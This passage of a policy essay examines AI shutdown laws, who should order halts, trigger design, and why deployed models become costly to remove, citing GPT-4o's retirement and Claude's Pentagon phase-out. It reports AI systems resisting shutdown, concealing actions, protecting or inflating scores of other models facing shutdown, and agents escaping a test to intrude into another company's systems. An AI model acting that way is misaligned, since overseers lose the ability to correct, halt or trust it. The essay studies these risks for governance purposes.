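U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 would instead apply before release, barring developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

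None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate AI bills. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues were still describing the kill-switch measures as proposals. Any bill that this Congress does not pass before it ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

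Newsom, who had vetoed the Californian bill, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026. Its stated purposes are to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". Such an order directs the state's own agencies. A new power to shut down private companies' models would normally need a statute, so California has not yet given anyone the authority to use a kill switch.

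The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. The remark in the title of Hale's report, about being "steamrolled" by superintelligences created in the United States, points to a difficulty for any country that hosts few of the leading developers. Britain could order a company to stop serving British users, or cut power to a data centre on its own soil, but the model would keep running abroad. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so the refusal leaves it relying on general law and companies' cooperation.

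### Who should give the order

Companies can act fastest because they know which programs are running and control the servers. OpenAI's central halt system takes 35 seconds once somebody decides to use it, and no ministry could match that from outside. But companies bear the cost of a halt while other people bear much of the risk, which is an argument against leaving the decision to them. OpenAI's staff let a test continue for 22 days after a relevant alert, even though no customer depended on it. Companies can reply that OpenAI later paused training without being ordered to, though the pause left its existing products in use.

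A government doesn't lose revenue when a particular model is shut down, though it may depend on the model itself, and it can compel a company that would rather wait. Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that such control helps the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network when Lieu introduced the bill. The German broadcaster DW observes that even this law would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. A company would still have to carry out the halt itself, but the threat of fines and a court order would give it a much stronger reason to comply than it has now.

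The main fear about governments is that they could switch off a company's most valuable product to punish the company or favour a rival. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gives reason for this fear, because the government disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic still accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The episode is a reason to legislate, because without a shutdown statute the government used a law written for exports, and the company had no published standard to challenge. H.R. 9917 would require a finding, a report to Congress and access to a court, but it would not prevent an official from interpreting "a goal nobody intended" very broadly.

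Governments may also lack the competence to enforce a shutdown order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, published in May 2026, reports that no Western government had built the real-time, independent auditing that enforcement would need. An authority that cannot inspect a system must either trust the company or halt more than it needs to.

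Some opponents argue that requiring a switch would itself be dangerous, as in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with guaranteed government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within a year. The article concedes that the comparison has limits. The two differ considerably, because the Clipper Chip gave outsiders a way in, whereas H.R. 9917 would leave the controls with the company, which can already stop serving a model on its own machines. Still, an attacker who gained control of a company's shutdown mechanism could cut off every hospital or utility that used its models. The risk grows with the number of systems one mechanism can halt, so separate switches for separate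 services would reduce it.

Courts are more independent than companies or ministries and hear both sides, but they are slow and usually act after the harm. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's incident data, 28 came from public-law cases, such as challenges to government decisions, and 13 from disputes between private parties. In one of the private disputes, an Italian court ruled in 2020 that the food-delivery company Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders was discriminatory and had to change. Litigation like this suits a system that treats people unfairly for years, but it is too slow to stop an agent that does its damage over a weekend.

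A court can also undo a halt. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the US Interior Department suspended new deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. The judge found the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not explained why a disaster on one rig meant that all the others posed an imminent danger. The department had also wrongly implied that outside experts who reviewed its safety report supported the moratorium.

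Drilling did not resume quickly after the ruling. In July the department replaced the order with a new one, which it explained more fully and based on the type of drilling equipment instead of the depth of the water. It lifted the new order in October. A determined government may therefore be able to maintain a halt even after losing in court, if it can give better reasons.

The case bears directly on a general halt to AI. If one company's agents escaped and the government ordered every frontier model shut down, the same question would arise about the other models. A company might also argue that the halt restricted speech. An order under H.R. 9917 would be less open to challenge because it would go to the company where the incident occurred and would have to be proportionate. But an order to shut down all of that company's models because of one would need evidence that the others shared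 its fault. The grounding of the 737 MAX was easier to defend because both aircraft that crashed were of that type.

The usual way to avoid court delays is to let an official act first and have a judge review the decision afterwards. Older safety laws vary in how far they allow this. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, effective for up to 60 days, if going to court first is impracticable. The EU's Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents requires authorities to prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

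The Clean Air Act's arrangement seems the best fit for a fast-moving AI incident. An official can act within hours, but the order expires, so the government must soon defend its evidence. An order under H.R. 9917 would continue until somebody lifted it. A rule like Seveso's would instead address officials' reluctance to act against a popular service, but it needs an agreed test for serious deficiency, which AI does not yet have.

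### Which triggers would fire in time

The power to order a halt achieves little if the trigger comes too late or depends on evidence that only the company has. The table compares the main triggers by when they come and who has the evidence.

| Trigger | Can it fire before serious harm? | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU article 26(5): use may present a risk | Yes | The deployer's own monitoring |
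| EU article 93(1)(c): action is necessary and appropriate | Yes | The provider's documents and the Commission's evaluations |
| Korea: urgent danger to life or body | Yes, but perhaps only just | People at the scene, or the company |
| Vietnam: a serious incident | Often not | Largely the company's report |
| H.R. 9917: interference with a shutdown | Yes | The company's records |
| H.R. 9917: ten deaths or $100 million in damage | No | Victims and public records, plus the company's records to trace the cause |
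| H.R. 9917: concealment by the system | Yes | Records that the system may have falsified |
| H.R. 9917: pursuit of an unintended goal | Yes | The company's records |
| S. 2938: deployment without federal evaluation | Yes | Material the developer hands over |

The trigger in H.R. 9917 that outsiders could most easily verify applies only after mass death or enormous damage. Even then, outsiders might not know whom to order to stop. Hugging Face, for example, could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it but could not tell whose system it was.

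The trigger for concealment can apply only when the concealment has partly failed, because a system that hid its actions completely would leave nothing to report. The trigger for interference with a shutdown can apply only after somebody has tried to shut the system down, so it helps when a system resists but not when an operator never gives the order.

The July 2026 incident exposes an ambiguity in the bill. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal their operator had not intended and entered another company's systems, which appears to be the fourth kind of covered incident. But this happened during a test, and the bill excludes events inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define other structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied until the test ended.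 DW raised a similar doubt about whether a kill switch would stop a product still in testing. The bill could remove the ambiguity by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches anything outside the test.

The reporting deadline would have caused a second problem, because a company has 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last copy it found. On 27 June, when an order could have prevented the intrusion, OpenAI's staff did not think they had an incident to report, so the government would have learned nothing from them and could not have ordered a stop.

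Earlier triggers would bring more false alarms. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of dangerous runs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 950 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of flagged runs would be dangerous. A flag would therefore be enough to justify pausing a run to inspect it, but not to determine that an incident had occurred, which H.R. 9917 requires for any emergency order. The bill would work better if its graded measures were compulsory and had a lower standard of evidence, so that officials could slow or isolate a system on a credible risk and reserve full shutdown for stronger proof.

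Better evidence would also have to come from people who do not answer to the company. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the information on which a decision to stop must be based. Companies have begun to give evaluators some access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluation group METR access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with four such organisations, announced in November, let it redact confidential information and request delays in publication. These evaluators might have questioned the decision of 27 June, but they could not have overruled it. Without a law guaranteeing their access, they keep it only as long as the company consents.

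## How an AI system becomes too costly to remove

An official with full legal power to halt an AI system still has to decide whether halting it is worth the cost. Suppose there is a chance p that the system will do harm H if it keeps running, and that halting it costs C. Someone who weighs only these three things will order the halt when

p × H > C

If the possible harm is $200 million and a halt costs $10 million, a chance of harm above 5 per cent justifies the halt. If a halt costs $100 million, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. Once a halt costs more than $200 million, even certain harm doesn't justify it. The off-switch works equally well in all three cases. The cost of a halt depends on how much work runs through the system, whether anyone can still do that work another way, and who would lose money, customers or a companion. People in charge may also give more weight to their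 own losses than to harm to strangers, which further raises the chance of harm they would require before halting the system.

### Lost work and lost skill

Short interruptions give the most direct measure of C. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data-protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from programmers evading the ban rather than returning to older methods.

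*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in shares declined during ChatGPT outages, presumably because some investors were using it to interpret news. The study is a poor guide to how much disruption an outage would cause today, because it covers a period when people used AI for much less of their work than they do now.

People who rely on an AI system for longer can also become worse at doing the work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed at the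 same time. If the AI did cause the decline, switching it off would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never used it.

Skills also disappear when the people who have them move to other jobs. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). At 40 hours a week, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Palantir sells such software and has an interest in making the saving look large. But even if the true saving were a tenth as large, a command that had reassigned its other planners could not quickly return to the old method.

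Some organisations do not know how much they depend on AI. In July 2026, the US Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) pointed out that this could be hard even to report on. Software companies buy components from one another, so a customer may not realise that an application relies on Claude. Such a customer cannot say how well it would work without its AI supplier. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt daily work around the world.

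### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's first attempt to retire its model GPT-4o lasted about a day. The company had released a successor, GPT-5, and saw the change as an upgrade.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it, and most users lost access to GPT-4o |
| 8 August 2025 | After protests, chief executive Sam Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using it |
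| 13 August 2025 | By this date Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal |
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in sensitive conversations, whichever one the user had chosen |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew the version that outside developers knew as the latest, but kept an older one available to them |

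Users protested most loudly in a question-and-answer session that Altman and colleagues held on Reddit the day after the launch. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reports that GPT-4o's removal was the biggest recurring theme there, and one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash* adds that people had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without warning.

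Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest over the loss of GPT-4o. About 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Posts complaining that the forced change took away users' choice were more likely to frame demands as users' rights, though the data cannot establish causation. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they provide little evidence of how many users agreed with the protesters.

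A vocal minority was enough because OpenAI could easily restore the model. It still had the model, and it had no safety emergency to cite to the people who objected. A company that had withdrawn a model for helping someone build a weapon would find the same protest easier to resist.

OpenAI did not reverse its second retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back after the first because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since given newer models more personality and more ways to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be about 700,000 people, based on the more than 700 million users ChatGPT had when GPT-5 launched. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them was higher.

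Users objected again to losing GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model before it disappeared. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concludes that users do not necessarily see a technically newer model as a replacement for an older one. Protest had reversed the first withdrawal within a day, delaying GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by 190 days, but it did not reverse the second.

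### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026, American defence users had to give up Claude, the first AI model cleared for classified military networks, while they were using it in a war. Its maker, Anthropic, would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Before the break, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

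On 27 February President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The military reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran after that order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to something else (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*).

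The Pentagon's deadline for ending its use of Anthropic moved twice. Six months from the first announcement would have been 27 August. A memo of 6 March gave users 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense found that the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. The March memo also allowed exemptions for critical missions with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

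In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, described the disruption caused by removing Claude. Staff had gone back to Excel for some searches of large datasets, and developers stood to lose agents they had built. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports that Microsoft asked for a pause in the ban to avoid hampering soldiers.

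Some people delayed on purpose. A technologist at the Pentagon said that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. This was reasonable, since waiting could save the agency from rebuilding its system twice. Court rulings kept the outcome uncertain until the end. On 27 August, a judge struck down the blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

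The removal nevertheless went faster than many insiders had predicted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better. By 11 October, Sankar was saying that the Pentagon had replaced Claude without operational impact. Both had reasons to describe the change as painless, because Michael was defending the policy and Sankar's company had done part of the work. Smaller firms had moved sooner, with ten defence companies backed by one investor starting to replace Claude within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

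Retraining users caused part of the delay. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. In June, Anthropic took only hours to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide, but customers had had just three days to come to rely on it.

CBS News reported that the March memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" but gave commanders up to 180 days to remove Claude from systems including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Either officials thought the danger was less urgent than the memo suggested, or they judged that an immediate halt would be worse. If Claude had been as dangerous as the memo implied, the delay would have been a serious failure.

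### Rivals, investors and advice from the system

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, the work went to Anthropic's competitors. Sankar listed xAI, OpenAI, Google and models with published weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. A developer that considers withdrawing its own model has to expect its customers to switch too. The more easily they can switch, the less a halt disrupts them and the more business the developer may lose. Competitors may not pause either. When OpenAI suspended part of its training in August 2026, Anthropic saw no need to follow.

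The clearest example of investor pressure at an AI company is the response to OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not withstand the reaction. Directors who ordered the withdrawal of a profitable model might face similar pressure, though staff and some investors could support them if the danger were clear.

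An AI system can also influence the decision by giving advice. One American official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. If that rule covered a memo on whether to stop using the AI, the system would help write the case for or against its own removal. It might slant the memo without any wish to survive, for example because it tends to agree with whoever is asking. Models in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments inflated the scores of other models that faced shutdown, so the risk is more than theoretical. But no model's advice is known to have caused the GPT-4o reversal or the Pentagon's delays.

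GPT-4o may have influenced its users less directly. OpenAI had to undo an update in April 2025 that had made the model too flattering, and later listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the emotional tuning that gives developers a reason to replace a model can also make it harder to replace.

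### Concern for the models themselves

The idea that retirement might harm a model adds to the pressure against removing it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed about its successors. It did not promise to act on those preferences or to keep old models running for customers.

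Anthropic gave four reasons. Some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value a particular model, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though the company considers this last point highly uncertain.

Keeping a model's weights can make a shutdown easier to order, because the decision can be reversed. It is less clear whether promising to keep them makes models more willing to shut down, because experiments gave conflicting results on whether models resist more when they expect never to run again.

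Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot, he considers protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Experimenters could test this prediction by training otherwise identical models with and without material teaching that their welfare matters, then ordering them to shut down.

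Public sympathy could make an AI system harder to remove even if Suleyman is right about consciousness. The title of Lai's paper comes from a plea not to "kill" GPT-4o, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese and English-speaking users who mourned it as a friend or companion. If many voters came to see a shutdown as a killing, an official who ordered one would lose political support. So far the effect has been modest. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the pleas, and Anthropic can still switch a model off under its promise.

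### Many reasonable delegations

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments have had to consider people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Each time an AI system does one of these jobs more cheaply, the institution needs people a little less and has less reason to listen to them. An organisation that refuses to delegate work to AI may lose out to one that delegates it. The effects can reinforce one another, for example when companies use profits from AI to lobby for laws that favour more of it.

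The inequality at the start shows the problem in simplified form. Suppose the possible harm is still $200 million, and a ministry hands twenty tasks to one system, each adding $10 million to the cost of halting it. Each handover saves money and raises the chance of harm needed to justify a halt by only five percentage points. After the twentieth, C equals H, and the ministry will not order a halt even if it is certain of the harm. No single decision made the system irremovable, and officials approved the last handover for much the same reasons as the first.

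Sienicki and Sienicki reply that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment. People who delegate may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Their loss of influence becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore it, and that needs separate evidence. Another reply is that people could use AI systems loyal to them to notice and resist the loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each system serve its designers' intentions is not enough, because the designers and their customers are also under competitive pressure.

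The events of 2025 and 2026 support part of each side's case. Dependence on a model can delay or reverse its removal. User pressure led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within a day of withdrawing it, and the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, which it had called a security risk. But OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, and Pentagon officials say the department had moved nearly all its work off Claude by September. Both cases count against the idea that a popular or deeply embedded model cannot be removed. The claim that a model could become permanently entrenched remains an inference from the direction of these pressures.

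These cases provide much less evidence about removing AI altogether, which is the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*. ChatGPT's users moved to a newer model, and the Pentagon replaced one supplier with several. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and wants the department to have many. Having many makes it easier to remove any one of them, but the department would still depend on AI. If all of them had to stop at once, because they shared a flaw or a government had ordered a general halt, the planners would need the old methods and enough people who still knew how to use them.

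## Institutional rules that keep a system removable

The ministry that handed twenty tasks to one AI system never had to decide whether it wanted the system to be permanent. A preventive constraint forces that decision earlier, while the system is still easy to remove. Lawmakers have long used such rules to keep agencies, emergency powers and presidents from outlasting their purpose. Five kinds of rule have a record worth examining. Many of their failures happened without anyone openly breaking the rule.

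### Expiry by default

Under expiry by default, permission lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Texas law sets such dates for state agencies. The Sunset Advisory Commission first reviews whether the state still needs an agency. The agency then ceases to exist on its date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years, according to the commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025).

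The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews in Texas since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, or 7 per cent of the number reviewed, and abolished another 54 while moving or merging their work. These shares understate how often a real deadline leads to abolition, because some of the bodies reviewed were never at risk of it. The commission's *Compliance Report* (2025) notes that nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in the 2024–25 cycle could not be abolished. Reviews more often change an agency than end it. Since 2001, 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law.

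The commission is reporting on its own success. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is less positive about sunset laws in general. It suggests that the first reviews eliminated a backlog of low-value agencies, after which agencies learned how to survive reviews and the process became routine.

Expiry can also end an organisation without ending its work. In 2025 the Texas legislature let the state's Lottery Commission lapse by not passing a renewal bill, and moved the lottery to another department. A company could likewise let one AI agent expire and give its work to another agent, which would help if the first agent was the problem but not if the work shouldn't have been given to AI at all.

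American emergency powers have a worse record. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless it is renewed, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. Yet the emergency over Iran that began in November 1979 was still in force 46 years later, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). A second emergency over Iran, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but presidents have kept renewing it since. At least four others, including one for the 2009 flu pandemic, appear to have been neither renewed nor formally ended. A deadline like this does little unless somebody notices that it has passed and acts on it.

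Renewal can also be a formality. President Trump extended an emergency over energy supply in January 2026 without any additional explanation (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). When Britain's House of Lords debated in 2003 whether to renew a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, four members spoke, including the minister asking for the renewal. Only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing the law that replaced that power, and such debates often last no more than 90 minutes, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*.

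*Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) still defends expiry dates. Its main evidence is Section 702, an American power to collect foreigners' communications, which Congress has had to renew repeatedly and has debated each time. It also argues that an expiry date would almost certainly have narrowed the open-ended authorisation of military force that Congress passed in 2001. The Iran emergency, which has lasted 46 years, makes that claim harder to accept. An expiry date may even help a sweeping measure pass, because legislators can tell themselves they will review it later. The cases probably differ because privacy campaigners oppose Section 702 whenever it is due for renewal, while hardly anyone campaigns against an old sanctions emergency.

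Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same default for AI agents, and Petrie's licensed chips would build it into hardware. Few people are likely to organise against an agent that quietly schedules deliveries, just as few organise against a sanctions emergency.

### What the default is worth over a year

Operators under pressure may fail to halt an AI system that they would remove if they had good information and were under no pressure. If they order a halt with probability 0.3 each quarter, the probability that the system is still running after a year is 0.7⁴, or 0.24.

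If the system's permission to operate instead expires every quarter, the system is removed at the first deadline unless someone renews it. But if reviewers grant renewal 95 per cent of the time, the probability that it survives four deadlines is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Used alone, expiry is more likely than the off-switch to remove the system only if the renewal rate is below 70 per cent, the share of quarters in which the operators fail to order a halt.

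An operator would normally keep the off-switch as well. If the two decisions are independent, the system must get through both each quarter:

| Arrangement | Chance of surviving a quarter | Chance of surviving the year |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch only | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Expiry only, nobody acts | 0 | 0 |
| Expiry only, half of renewals granted | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Expiry only, 95% of renewals granted | 0.95 | 0.81 |
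| Both, 95% of renewals granted | 0.665 | 0.20 |
| Both, but renewal reassures operators, who now halt with probability 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Adding a lax review to an off-switch helps slightly, reducing the unwanted system's chance of survival from 0.24 to 0.20. The last row shows a more worrying result: if operators take each renewal as a certificate of safety and become a little less willing to order a halt, the system is more likely to survive than it would be with no expiry date.

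The default therefore helps only if renewal is a real decision, which an auditor can partly check from the record. A reviewer who refused 5 per cent of applications would have less than a one in twenty chance of granting 60 in a row, so 60 renewals without a refusal suggest a refusal rate below 5 per cent. All 60 systems may have deserved renewal, so the auditor could test the reviewer by submitting a few applications that ought to fail.

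### Separating those who run a system from those who judge it

Renewal is more likely to be a real decision if the people deciding do not profit from the outcome. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that this separation is part of what governing means, so a football team that officiates at its own match is not refereeing at all. Sawaf thinks most AI oversight is not governance in this sense, because either developers oversee themselves or outside regulators depend on their cooperation. In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and none did.

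Sawaf's point about words proves less than intended, because a company that checks its own models can still catch faults, and Sawaf grants that internal safety work brings measurable improvement. The practical worry that cooperation becomes least reliable when the stakes are highest is sounder.

Courts that rule on presidential term limits are formally separate from the president, but they have rarely stopped presidents from evading those limits. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 occasions in 106 countries since 2000 when a president's final term was due to end. It found 60 attempts to evade the limit, 40 of which succeeded. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to halt an attempt, while Niger's tried and failed. Courts more often helped presidents, playing some part in 30 per cent of the successful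 attempts.

Presidents appoint judges, and a president who stays longer appoints more of them, so the courts' formal independence can weaken during the long tenure it is supposed to prevent. The same could happen to reviewers of an AI system if they get their budget from its operator or hope to work there next. In 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last.

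Sawaf proposes a judgement layer for AI that is connected to the running system but stands outside it. Outside authorities could see what the system was doing and inspect the layer's decisions. Bank and drug regulators already have both access and independence, so the combination is feasible. A law would probably have to compel developers to accept the layer. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in 2026 have access, but none can refuse permission for a model to keep running.

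### Limits on what a system may control

Some kinds of control matter more than others because they can make removing a system harder or less effective. A system with money can rent another server. If it runs infrastructure, halting it does more damage. A system that controls its own oversight can influence the case for keeping it, and one that chooses its successor can pick a system that behaves the same way, so that replacing it changes nothing.

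Presidents have used several of these to stay in power. Versteeg and colleagues sorted the 60 attempts by main method:

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Having courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

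The study's introduction gives a lower success rate for delayed elections, about two-thirds. Most rows have too few cases for fine comparisons. Still, asking a friendly court worked five times out of six, while amendment, which usually needs a large majority in parliament or a referendum, failed in 15 of 40 cases.

Controlling a successor was the least successful method. Vladimir Putin managed it with Dmitry Medvedev, but four of the six presidents who tried it failed. A human placeholder has his own ambitions and powers once in office, but a successor model may not be so independent, because it could be a near copy of the outgoing system or a model that system helped to train and grade. In experiments by Song's team, models already protected other models from shutdown. A rule that prevents a system from influencing the choice of its successor is therefore more important for AI than the history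 of placeholder presidents suggests.

An organisation that retires every agent on schedule may still be unable to part with the company that supplies them, so the rule also has to cover the supplier. Mexico's term limits similarly removed presidents but not their party. Each president can serve only one term, yet the PRI won every presidential election from 1938 until 2000, with eleven different presidents.

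Spending limits are the easiest to write. The hospital group in the earlier example halted its purchasing agent after 40 orders, but missed a second program that placed ten more every hour. A cap of 70 orders a day across all the hospital's accounts would have stopped that program within three hours, even if nobody had found it. The cap would also have blocked urgent purchases on a day of unusually high demand, so someone would have needed the authority to lift it. The cap would offer little protection if the agent could lift it, or could persuade a busy clerk to do so whenever it asked.

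### Fallback capacity and rehearsed exits

During the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued banks because closing them seemed worse. To keep large banks removable, American law now requires the largest ones to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which set out how to close a bank while its essential services continue. Regulators ask many smaller banks for similar plans. The bank failures of 2023 were a hard test of this approach.

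Silicon Valley Bank had filed a plan in December 2022 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and deals with failed banks. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and they were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had withdrawn less than $17 billion over about ten days in 2008. The FDIC found no acceptable buyer for Silicon Valley Bank over the weekend. On 12 March the government protected all the bank's deposits, including those above the insured limit of $250,000, because it feared the run would spread.

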